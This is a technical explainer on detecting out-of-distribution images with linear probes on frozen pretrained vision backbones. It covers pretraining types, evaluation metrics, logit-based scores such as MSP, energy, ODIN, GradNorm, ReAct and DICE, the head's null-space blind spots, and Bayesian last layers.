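# Out-of-distribution detection with linear probes on large pretrained networks

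## Linear probing and the task of rejecting out-of-distribution inputs

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list. If the list contains ten kinds of vehicles and animals, the classifier will label even a photograph of a hotdog as one of them, such as a truck or a frog. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses this by also deciding whether a picture belongs to any of the listed classes, so that a system can reject pictures that don't or pass them to a person.

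Most research on the problem used networks trained from scratch on the listed classes, and a hotdog is new to such a network. Many classifiers now consist of a large network that someone else trained on millions or billions of images, left unchanged, with one small layer trained on top. The large network has very likely processed pictures of hotdogs already, but it is hard to say in advance whether this helps. A network that represents hotdogs well might separate them clearly from trucks, or it might produce a strong signal that the small layer then misclassifies.

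### How a linear probe works

The large network, called the backbone, turns an image x into a feature vector z, a list of numbers whose length d is the same for every image. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network still used as a standard test case, gives d = 2,048. ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence), gives d = 768. A backbone pretrained on classification has an output layer for its original classes. The user removes that layer and uses its input as z.

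Linear probing trains a single linear layer, the head, on these vectors. For K classes the head holds a K × d matrix W and a vector b of K offsets, and it computes K numbers, the logits, as Wz + b. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k | x) = exp(w_k · z + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j)

where w_k is the k-th row of W. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the training images x and their correct labels y. As Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, set it out, linear probing minimises this loss over the head's weights only, whereas full fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights as well.

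For a single training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_k is (p(k | x) − 1)z if k is the correct class and p(k | x)z if it is not. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the correct class's row towards z and every other row away from z, each in proportion to the error in that class's probability. This is logistic regression, and because z is fixed, the loss is convex in W and b, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For detection, it matters that the loss includes no images from outside the K classes. It also matters that the K probabilities must sum to one, because even the strangest input then receives a probability of at least 1/K for some class.

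A frozen backbone gives the same z for the same image every time, so z can be computed once and reused. *CanViT* (2026) uses this to train linear probes for five sizes of DINOv3, a family of Vision Transformers that Meta published in 2025. It first runs the backbone over ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and saves the feature vectors to disk. Training then reads these vectors without loading any images. Random cropping has to happen before the backbone runs, so each stored pass holds one set of random crops. Four of the five probes used ten stored passes and went through each of them twice. Each training step took so little computation that an automatic search over the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate and other settings became practical on the full training set. The probes correctly classified between 81.4% (smallest backbone) and 87.7% (largest) of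 ImageNet's validation images.

Much of the method's appeal comes from the small size of the head. A ten-class head on ResNet-50 has 10 × 2,048 weights and 10 offsets, or 20,490 parameters. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) lists the backbone at 23.5 million parameters without its ImageNet output layer, so training adjusts less than 0.1% of the total. On the largest DINOv3 backbone, with 6.7 billion parameters and d = 4,096, a ten-class head has 40,970 parameters, about six for every million in the backbone. The features also take little storage. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of vehicle and animal, has 50,000 training images, and their ResNet-50 features take up about 410 megabytes at four bytes per number.

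Freezing the backbone has other advantages. One backbone can serve many heads, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, stress that a single pass through it can then feed several tasks at once, which saves computation on small devices. A head with few weights can also be trained on little data. The five tasks on which Marković and colleagues probed DINOv3 had training sets of roughly 1,000 to 75,800 images. Freezing does not necessarily reduce accuracy much, either. *DINOv2* (2023) reported only modest gains on ImageNet from fine-tuning the model's backbone, and Siméoni and colleagues later reached state-of-the-art results in object detection and image segmentation with a frozen backbone, though their trained decoders were much larger than a linear layer. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, called linear probing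 the most common form of lightweight tuning, and the papers from 2026 suggest that it remains a routine choice.

The head cannot add information that z lacks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to 15 vision backbones on 18 datasets. On the final-layer output of one DINOv2 model, a linear probe correctly classified 99.6% of test images in a dataset of flower species but 4.8% in RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images of cells. RxRx1 is hard for any method, so the backbone may not be the only reason for the low score. *Stranger Things* (2026) examined a narrower failure by measuring how much worse classifiers do on objects that appear without their usual neighbours. For a standard probe on DINOv3, the gap was 23.9 points. Altering the head's training images reduced it to 6.0 at best, and the paper attributes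 the remainder to the frozen features.

The choice of z is partly a convention, and work on OOD detection has mostly used the network's final vector. Linear probes began as a diagnostic tool. In 2017 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio attached them to successive layers of a network to see where class information became readable, and found that accuracy rose with depth. For today's general-purpose backbones, the last layer is often not the best place for a probe. Odonnat and colleagues found that a vector from inside the final transformer block, taken just after its activation function, gave higher accuracy than the block's output in 63.7% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. At the one model size they compared across families, the average gain was 0.4 points for DINOv3 and 2.3 points for an older supervised transformer.

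### Three kinds of pretraining

Two backbones with the same architecture can arrange the same images very differently in feature space, because the arrangement depends on the pretraining objective.

In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human labels for images, which usually come from ImageNet for openly available models. Because the original output layer was also linear, the backbone had to make the 1,000 classes separable by flat boundaries, which pushes images of the same class into a common region. ImageNet has a hotdog class, so a supervised ImageNet backbone has learned to group hotdogs together.

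Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. A typical method makes two randomly altered copies of one picture, with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give them similar vectors. A network could meet that demand by giving every image the same vector. *Adaptive Similarity Bootstrapping for Self-Distillation based Representation Learning* (2023) distinguishes two common ways of preventing this. Contrastive learning adds negative pairs, made of different pictures, and minimises a loss such as

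−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the two copies, each s⁻ is the similarity to some other picture, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls when copies of one picture move together and other pictures move away. Two different hotdogs normally count as a negative pair, so nothing in the objective asks for a hotdog region. MoCo v2, a backbone that recurs in the experiments on OOD detection, is of this type.

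Self-distillation uses no negative pairs. Two versions of the network process the two copies, one version learns to match the other's output, and an asymmetry between them prevents collapse to a single vector. In *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) place BYOL and DINO in this family. They place SwAV, which compares the clusters to which the two copies belong, in a separate family with roots in canonical correlation analysis. Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, are also self-supervised, but Miyai and colleagues left them out of their study because the autoencoders' final features hold too much pixel-level detail for a linear head to classify well.

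Self-supervised methods have improved quickly. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which reached 80.1% on ImageNet with a linear probe, and the largest DINOv3 model reached 88.4% in 2025. The training data grew as well. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1,689 million of them for balanced coverage of visual concepts. They then added images that resembled chosen benchmark datasets, as well as several complete public datasets, including ImageNet, which on its own supplied a tenth of the training batches. "Self-supervised" therefore means that the network never received ImageNet's labels, although it did train on the images.

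The third kind, image-text pretraining, uses pictures together with the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million such pairs. One network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and training makes the two vectors of a matching pair similar. Siméoni and colleagues call such models weakly supervised because captions carry some class information, though loosely and without a fixed list of classes. CLIP needs no head to classify an image, because a user can compare the image's vector with the vectors of the class names. However, Miyai and colleagues note that linear probing is a common way to adapt CLIP when words describe the classes poorly.

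Supervised, self-supervised and image-text backbones now reach similar linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues list 88.4% for the self-supervised DINOv3, 89.3% and 89.1% for two recent image-text backbones (Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2), and 89.5% for a supervised network with 22 billion parameters, though the last figure comes from a slightly different protocol. This accuracy doesn't measure how a backbone treats images outside the probe's classes.

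### A score, a threshold and a decision

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the detector accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) and returns the head's most probable class. If S(x) < λ, it rejects the input as OOD. A simple choice for S is the largest of the K softmax probabilities, which should be lower when the object belongs to none of the K classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, gives the score the opposite sign, so high values mean OOD.

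One can set λ without OOD images by scoring held-out ID images and picking the value that 95% of them exceed. Many detectors have other settings to tune, and Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for tuning them on the same OOD images used for testing, which makes results look better than a user could expect. Their benchmark supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from categories that do not occur in the test.

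The downstream task alone determines what is ID. An image is ID if it belongs to one of the K classes of the head and OOD otherwise, even if the backbone was pretrained on that exact image. The same image can therefore be ID for one head and OOD for another on the same backbone. For example, when Miyai and colleagues used a 30-class selection from ImageNet as OOD data, they could keep the hotdog class if the head's task was CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but had to remove it for Food-101, which includes hot dogs. For CIFAR-100 they also removed images that were likely to show people, because "man", "woman" and "child" are classes there.

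Zhang and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where the class is in-distribution but the image looks different, as with a blurred dog or a drawing of one. An ideal detector rejects the first and accepts the second, because a change of style leaves an image in-distribution. A detector that only reacts to unusual-looking images will reject both, and tests can't detect this flaw unless they include altered in-distribution images.

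Zhang and colleagues also formally define the goal as finding a detector with the lowest open space risk. If the detector accepts a share a of OOD inputs and a share c of ID inputs, the risk is a / (a + c), which is the share of accepted inputs that are OOD when both kinds arrive equally often. Accepting 20% of OOD inputs and 95% of ID inputs gives 0.20 / 1.15, or about 17%. An obvious weakness of this measure is that a detector that accepts only a handful of very typical ID images has a risk of zero. In practice, researchers use measures that account for both kinds of error.

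### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting one half. For example, if three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.5, the ID image scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs. The exception is the pair 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. A value well below 50% means that the scores carry information but in the wrong direction, because OOD images tend to score higher than ID images.

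AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparisons but somewhat removed from practice, where a deployed detector uses a single threshold. FPR95 measures performance at one threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so λ can be no higher than 0.6. At λ = 0.6, the detector accepts the OOD image at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.5, so FPR95 is 50%.

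Published values need careful reading because the metric's name does not specify which class is positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so they report the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, that threshold must lie above 0.7, which rejects one of the three ID images, so the same five scores give 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

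Neither measure depends on how often OOD inputs occur, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of them than a real system would receive. Miyai and colleagues used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images in most of their tests. Suppose instead that 10 of every 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%. It will reject eight of the ten OOD inputs and about 50 ID inputs, so most rejections will be false alarms even though the detector's FPR95 would look respectable in a results table.

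### Familiar or unfamiliar, near or far

Miyai and colleagues use the term PT-OOD data (for "pre-trained"), or more plainly familiar OOD data, for OOD images that a pretrained backbone already has information about. These images must resemble the pretraining data in both visual appearance and class. The standard example is a web photograph of a hotdog given to a classifier of vehicles and animals whose backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. The photograph need not have been in the pretraining set. For their tests, Miyai and colleagues used images from ImageNet's validation and test sets, which have the same classes and look as the training images but were not used in training. They expect such inputs to be common in applications open to the web, and they note that a malicious user could send them on purpose. In their experiments, probes on several widely used backbones often accepted these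 inputs.

Unfamiliar OOD data are unlike the pretraining data. For these, Miyai and colleagues used scene pictures and CIFAR images that had been reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged again to 224 × 224, assuming that an ImageNet backbone has no information about such blurred images. The line between familiar and unfamiliar is not sharp, though. Many objects in the CIFAR pictures are also in ImageNet, so mainly the blur makes them unfamiliar. Other images look like ImageNet images but belong to none of its classes, such as the plants and animals in a subset of the iNaturalist collection. Miyai and colleagues treated that subset as a separate case for ImageNet backbones and as familiar for CLIP, whose 400 million web images probably cover most natural photographs. The unfamiliar region must be smaller still for DINOv3, whose training collection is four times larger and deliberately balanced.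 Outsiders cannot check most of that collection image by image, because the Instagram pool is not open to inspection, so they have to judge familiarity from its likely content.

An older distinction sorts OOD inputs into near and far by how close they are in meaning to the ID classes. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet as near, since both show specific objects, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. When ImageNet is the ID task, its 1,000 classes are so varied that meaning no longer gives a clear ordering, so the benchmark sorts the OOD sets by how hard they were to detect. Near OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by construction.

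The two distinctions are independent because one compares the input with the pretraining data and the other with the head's classes. The table gives an example of each combination for a head trained on CIFAR-10 over an ImageNet backbone.

| | Near: close in meaning to the vehicles and animals | Far: distant from them in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the backbone** | a web photograph of an alligator | a web photograph of a hotdog |
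| **Unfamiliar to the backbone** | a 32 × 32 picture of a camel, enlarged | a handwritten digit |

An image's column depends on the head's classes, and its row depends on the backbone's pretraining data. With a new head for pizza and hamburger, the hotdog would become near and the alligator far, and both would stay familiar. With a backbone pretrained only on medical scans, all four images would be unfamiliar. For a network trained from scratch on the ID training set, similarity to the training data and similarity to the ID classes largely coincide, which may be why researchers distinguished only near from far for years.

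Whether OOD data is near or far also doesn't determine how difficult a test is when the ID task changes. Marković and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability of ordinary probes on a large DINOv3 backbone as the OOD score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID task and CIFAR-100 as near OOD data, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives was 3.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID task and house numbers as far OOD data, it was 27.6%. A head with 100 classes, many of them easy to confuse, assigns lower maximum probabilities to ID images, so the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of them. Comparisons between detectors or backbones are therefore most informative when the ID task stays fixed.

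## Detectors that use the output of the linear head

A head-based score depends on the trained head, usually through the K logits f_k = w_k · z + b_k or the softmax probabilities p_k. These scores are post hoc, so a user can add them to a trained probe, and most need almost no computation beyond the logits. Researchers developed most of them between 2016 and 2022 for networks trained from scratch on the ID classes. Comparisons from those years used such networks, so the ranking may differ on a frozen backbone. As before, a higher S means a more in-distribution input.

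### Scores that depend only on the logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the oldest and simplest of these scores:

S_MSP = max_k p_k

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detection score and warned that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence when viewed in isolation. MSP is useful for ranking inputs, but a value of 0.9 does not mean that the input has a 90% chance of being in-distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to beat, and in 2026 Marković and colleagues used it to score every head they compared.

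MSP has more trouble when a head has many similar classes. Suppose a ten-class head gives a photograph of a husky a logit of 8 for "husky", 8 for "wolf" and 0 for everything else. The MSP is 0.50, although the head has strong evidence that the image shows one of the two. An OOD image with one logit of 3 and nine of 0 has an MSP of 0.69, so it looks more in-distribution than the husky. To avoid this, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the largest logit itself, known as MaxLogit:

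S_MaxLogit = max_k f_k

The husky now scores 8 and the OOD image 3. In their tests, the change raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 90.1% to 90.2%. With a network trained on the 365 scene classes in Places365, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, though the OOD sets in that average include random noise and computer-generated blobs. On a separate set of real scene photographs, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

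The same paper tried a second answer to the problem, KL matching, which keeps the probabilities but compares them with what is normal for each class. For each class k, it averages the probability vectors of held-out ID images that the head assigns to k, which gives a template d_k. The score is

S_KL = −min_k KL(p ‖ d_k)

where KL(p ‖ d) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / d_j) measures how far the vector p is from d. If huskies typically split their probability with wolves, the husky template will show the same split, and the photograph will match it well. KL matching needs held-out ID images but not their labels. It did about as well as MaxLogit, with an average AUROC of 88.7% against 87.2% on ImageNet and 85.8% for both on Places365, so Hendrycks and colleagues preferred the simpler score. Cost is a further drawback for very large heads. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution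 Detection* (2023) points out that it grows with the square of the number of classes, because each input's K probabilities have to be compared with K templates. At 1,000 classes this is manageable, but at tens of thousands it becomes prohibitive.

The energy score uses all the logits without normalising them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

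S_energy = T log Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

and the usual choice is T = 1. (In physics the negative of this quantity is a free energy, hence the name.) The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, so at T = 1 the energy score lies between MaxLogit and MaxLogit + log K. For ten classes, the two scores differ by at most 2.3, and when one logit dominates they are almost equal. The energy score is in effect a smoothed MaxLogit that gives some extra credit when several classes have high logits.

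The three scores are linked by a simple identity at T = 1:

log S_MSP = S_MaxLogit − S_energy

Liu and colleagues use this equation to explain why MSP discards information. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD images. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an ID image an MSP of 1.00 and a picture of a house number an MSP of 0.99. Their energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, are much easier to separate.

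On average over six OOD datasets, the energy score reduced that network's FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six datasets. Energy does not lower FPR95 on every network. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists an FPR95 of 37.2% for MSP and 48.3% for energy on a different network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with nearly equal AUROC (89.8% and 90.0%). A user choosing between them for a new probe should probably test both.

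For a linear head, the training loss alone does not support Liu and colleagues' further argument that the energy score is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would give it a firmer basis than MSP. Adding the same vector u to every row of W raises every logit by u · z. This changes the energy score and MaxLogit by u · z but leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy unchanged. The loss therefore determines only the differences between logits, and their overall level depends on the initial weights and on any weight penalty. With plain gradient descent, the gradients for the K rows of W sum to zero on every image, so the sum of the rows keeps its initial value. If the head starts at zero, the logits of every input sum to zero throughout training, and a high MaxLogit means that one class has a logit far above the average.

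This also helps in judging the score that Liang and colleagues proposed, LogitGap. They observed that ID images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than OOD images, and so they average the gap between them. With the logits sorted from largest, f₍₁₎, to smallest, f₍K₎, the score is

S_LogitGap = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{j=2..N} (f₍₁₎ − f₍j₎)

where N = K uses every class and a smaller N drops the least likely ones, whose logits are mostly noise. The default is a fifth of the classes. An alternative procedure picks N with at most 100 ID images and artificial outliers, which it makes by interpolating between ID features and adding noise.

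When the logits sum to zero, LogitGap with N = K equals MaxLogit times K / (K − 1), so the two scores rank inputs in the same order. Any improvement over MaxLogit on such a head has to come from leaving out classes (N < K). In the CIFAR-10 test, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 34.9%, against 48.2% for MaxLogit and 37.2% for MSP. If that test used the default, N was 2 and the score was the gap between the two largest logits, which is closely related to MSP but does not flatten out as MSP does near 1. On CLIP without a trained head, with ImageNet as the ID task, LogitGap had an average AUROC of 79.2%, against 77.2% for the softmax score. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap has no more false positives than the softmax score, but the proof requires a softmax temperature above 2(K − 1). For ten classes this is 18, so the theorem does not cover MSP at its usual temperature of 1. They did not test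 linear probes on a frozen backbone.

### Feature changes that leave every logit the same

All of these scores are functions of the K logits, and this limits what they can detect. Suppose two images have features z and z + δ, and δ is orthogonal to every row of W, so that w_k · δ = 0 for all k. Then

w_k · (z + δ) + b_k = w_k · z + b_k

for every class. The logits are identical, and so are MSP, MaxLogit, energy, KL matching and LogitGap, however long δ is.

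The rows of W span a space of at most K dimensions. The displacements δ that leave the logits unchanged form the null space of W, which has dimension d − rank(W). A ten-class head on ResNet-50 has ten rows in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so at most ten independent directions affect its logits and at least 2,038 do not. If the rows sum to zero, at most nine directions affect them. When W has rank ten, a displacement in a random direction has on average 10/2,048 of its squared length, or about 0.5%, in the part that affects the logits.

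For example, let W have the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), with b = 0. An ID image has the features (3, 0.5, 0.2), and an outlier has (3, 0.5, 4). The outlier is far from the ID image along the third axis, but both rows of W are zero there, so both images get the logits (6, 1). Both therefore have an MSP of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993 and an energy score of log(e⁶ + e¹) = 6.007, and no threshold on either score can accept one image and reject the other.

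Real differences between images are not random, so the number of ignored dimensions doesn't determine how often OOD images differ from ID images in the ignored directions. There is reason to expect that some do, because gradient steps only add multiples of ID feature vectors to the rows of W. A head that starts at zero therefore gives no weight to a direction that no ID image uses, and an unusual image might stand out in that direction. This is less of a problem for heads with many classes. A 1,000-class head on ViT-B/16, where d = 768, may have no null space, although a score that reduces all the logits to one number still maps many different feature vectors to the same value.

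*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che et al., 2024) gives this argument for the energy score and describes the null space as a set of blind spots. It also considers directions that affect the logits only weakly. If δ lies in the row space of W, the logits change by at least σ_min ‖δ‖ in length, where σ_min is the smallest non-zero singular value of W. When σ_min is small, an outlier can be far from the ID images in feature space and still have almost the same energy.

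The proposed remedies are an extra linear layer that shortens the feature vector before the head, and a training penalty that keeps σ_min from getting small. Together, when added to a method that trains on synthetic outliers, they reduced the average FPR95 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 40.0% to about 35.9%. For a linear probe on a frozen backbone, however, the extra layer would not reduce the number of directions of z that the logits ignore, because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single K × d matrix, whose rank is still at most K. The penalty on σ_min could still help with the weakly weighted directions.

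### Detectors that add something to the logits

Several head-based detectors also depend on the image, on the size of z or on its individual coordinates. They can therefore sometimes separate inputs with equal logits, but none of them measures the ignored part of z directly. (ViM, a hybrid with the feature-based detectors, comes closer to doing so.)

ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), changes the MSP procedure in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, and it slightly alters the image before scoring it. In the notation of *Igeood* (2022), the altered image is

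x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

where ŷ is the predicted class and ε is a small step size. Each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction makes the predicted class more probable. The score is the largest probability for x̃ at temperature T. The method works if the alteration raises the score of ID images more than that of OOD images, which is what the ODIN paper observed.

The temperature alone cannot reveal anything in the null space. When T is large, the largest probability is approximately

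(1/K) · [1 + Σ_j (f₍₁₎ − f₍j₎) / (KT)]

which ranks inputs in the same order as LogitGap with N = K. ODIN's partial escape comes from the altered image. To first order, the alteration raises log p_ŷ by

(ε / T) · ‖J(x)ᵀ (w_ŷ − Σ_k p_k w_k)‖₁

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Two images with identical logits can have different J(x), and ODIN then gives them different scores. It measures how easily small pixel changes can strengthen the prediction, which may or may not be related to the part of z that the head ignores.

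ODIN needs a backward pass through the whole backbone and then a second forward pass, so a user cannot compute it from stored features. Its settings also need tuning. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method searched 21 values of ε on an equal mix of ID and OOD images and repeated the search for every OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* proposed a search that needs no OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of most of their comparisons because of this tuning. When they combined it with MaxLogit, the average AUROC rose from 87.2% to 88.8% on ImageNet and from 85.8% to 86.5% on Places365.

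GradNorm also uses a gradient, but one that needs no backward pass through the backbone. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, start from the distance between a uniform distribution over the classes, u, and the predicted probabilities:

D = KL(u ‖ p) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k − log K

The score is the size of the gradient of D with respect to the head's weights. Since log p_k = f_k − log Σ_j exp(f_j), the derivative with respect to a logit is

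∂D/∂f_k = p_k − 1/K

Because f_k = w_k · z + b_k, the chain rule multiplies this by z:

∂D/∂w_k = (p_k − 1/K) z

Adding up the absolute values of all K × d entries gives a product:

S_GradNorm = Σ_k Σ_i |p_k − 1/K| · |z_i| = ‖z‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|

The gradient norm is thus the norm of the feature vector times the distance of the prediction from uniform, so it can be calculated from z and p without computing a gradient.

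On a network trained on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 74.7% for the first factor alone, 81.7% for the second and 86.3% for the product, compared with 82.7% for the energy score. Gradients from the last layer worked better than gradients from the whole network, which gave 81.1%. However, AUROC fell from 84.2% on the smallest network in one family to 78.9% on the largest.

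GradNorm can detect differences in the head's null space only through ‖z‖₁. ResNet-50's final features are never negative, so ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coordinates and adds just one direction to the ten that a ten-class head uses. The score also relies on OOD images having smaller features. In the three-dimensional example, the second factor is 0.987 for both images, while ‖z‖₁ is 3.7 for the ID image and 7.5 for the outlier. The resulting GradNorm scores, 3.65 and 7.40, separate the images but rank the outlier as more in-distribution. The assumption about feature size held on the ImageNet network, but it need not hold for a backbone pretrained on other data or in another way. Miyai and colleagues measured AUROC values far below 50% for GradNorm on familiar images with MoCo v2.

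ReAct and DICE keep the energy score but change how the head computes the logits. Yiyou Sun, Chuan Guo and Yixuan Li introduced ReAct in 2021 after observing that OOD images often produce a few unusually large activations, which inflate the logits. ReAct cuts every coordinate off at a ceiling c before applying the head:

z̄_i = min(z_i, c), S_ReAct = log Σ_k exp(w_k · z̄ + b_k)

A typical c is the 90th percentile of the activations on ID images, so most ID activations stay as they are.

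The ceiling makes the logits a non-linear function of z, so some changes in the null space can affect ReAct's score. For a class with weights (1, 1) and no offset, the features (2, 2) and (4, 0) both give a logit of 4. A ceiling of c = 3 changes the second vector to (3, 0) and lowers its logit to 3, but leaves the first unchanged. ReAct helps only if the cut-off coordinate has some weight in the head. In the three-dimensional example, a ceiling of 3.5 lowers the outlier's third coordinate from 4 to 3.5, but both rows of the head have a zero there, so the logits remain (6, 1). Features from a Vision Transformer can also be negative, and a ceiling doesn't change unusually large negative values.

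DICE, which Sun and Li published in 2022, removes weights instead. It first estimates how much feature i usually contributes to class k by multiplying w_ki by the average of z_i over the ID training images. It then keeps a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest contributions, and sets the others to zero. With a mask M that is 1 for the kept weights and 0 elsewhere, the score is

S_DICE = log Σ_k exp(Σ_i M_ki w_ki z_i + b_k)

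DICE is based on the idea that most weights contribute little to recognising a class, but together can add a lot of noise to the logits of an OOD image. It had the highest AUROC of the six head-based scores that Miyai and colleagues tried on familiar images. Masking does not shrink the null space, because the masked matrix still has only K rows and its logits respond to at most K directions. These directions differ from the original ones, so DICE can separate some inputs that the unmasked head cannot, but can no longer separate some others.

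The table lists the scores of the two images in the three-dimensional example.

| Score | ID image (3, 0.5, 0.2) | Outlier (3, 0.5, 4) | Dependence on more than the logits Wz + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.993 | 0.993 | none |
| MaxLogit | 6 | 6 | none |
| Energy | 6.007 | 6.007 | none |
| KL matching | same for both | same for both | none |
| LogitGap | 5 | 5 | none |
| ODIN | depends on the image | depends on the image | derivatives of the backbone |
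| GradNorm | 3.65 | 7.40 | sum of absolute feature values |
| ReAct, c = 3.5 | 6.007 | 6.007 | coordinates above the ceiling |
| DICE, keeping the two non-zero weights | 6.007 | 6.007 | a different set of at most K directions |

### Bayesian last layers on frozen features

An ordinary probe has one fixed value for each weight, even where the training images provided little evidence about it. A Bayesian last layer replaces each value with a probability distribution. If an image's feature vector has a large component in a direction where the weights are uncertain, its logits are also uncertain, and the head should be less confident. A Bayesian last layer deals with the null space more directly than ODIN, GradNorm or ReAct, because a weight with a mean of zero can still have a large variance.

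Marković and colleagues built such a head, IBProbit, for frozen DINOv3 features. The weights of class k follow a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ, and all classes share the same Σ. Training involves no gradient descent. For each batch, the method first adds a small amount of noise q to the variance in every direction, then updates the distribution with the batch's features and labels by closed-form formulas. If Z holds the batch's feature vectors as rows, the covariance becomes

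Σ_new = [(Σ + qI)⁻¹ + ZᵀZ]⁻¹

The variance is small in directions that are common in the training features, where ZᵀZ is large, and stays high in rare directions. Without the added noise, repeated passes over the data would shrink Σ towards zero, and the head would become an ordinary probe with fixed weights.

For a new image, the head divides every class score by the same number:

a_k = μ_k · z / s(z), s(z) = √(1 + q‖z‖² + zᵀΣz)

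Here z includes an extra constant 1 that replaces the offset. The class probabilities are proportional to Φ(a_k) / Φ(−a_k), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Dividing all scores by s(z) cannot change the predicted class, but it lowers the confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling, which fits a single divisor on held-out ID images, is the special case where s is the same for every input.

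In the three-dimensional example, we use the rows of W as the means, ignore the offset and set q to zero. We also assume that training has reduced the variance to 0.01 along the first two axes but left it at its starting value of 1 along the third. Then s is 1.06 for the ID image and 4.13 for the outlier. The MSP stays above 0.999 for the ID image but falls to 0.90 for the outlier, even though the means give both the same class scores. Σ depends only on the features, not the labels, so zᵀΣz is essentially a feature-based measure of how unusual an input is, and it enters the score through the head.

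Marković and colleagues compared IBProbit with an ordinary probe plus temperature scaling and with Variational Bayesian Last Layers (VBLL), an earlier Bayesian head trained with gradient descent. All three used the same features from a DINOv3 backbone with d = 1,280 and MSP as the score. The table gives FPR95, averaged over ten training runs.

| ID task | OOD images | Ordinary probe | VBLL | IBProbit |
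|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

IBProbit accepted the fewest OOD images in all three tests and had slightly higher classification accuracy than the other heads. The search for its settings used only held-out ID images, and storing the covariance takes only about 3 megabytes. However, on CIFAR-100 it had the highest cross-entropy of the three heads on ID test images. All the OOD images were small pictures that had been enlarged, so the tests probably cover only unfamiliar OOD data.

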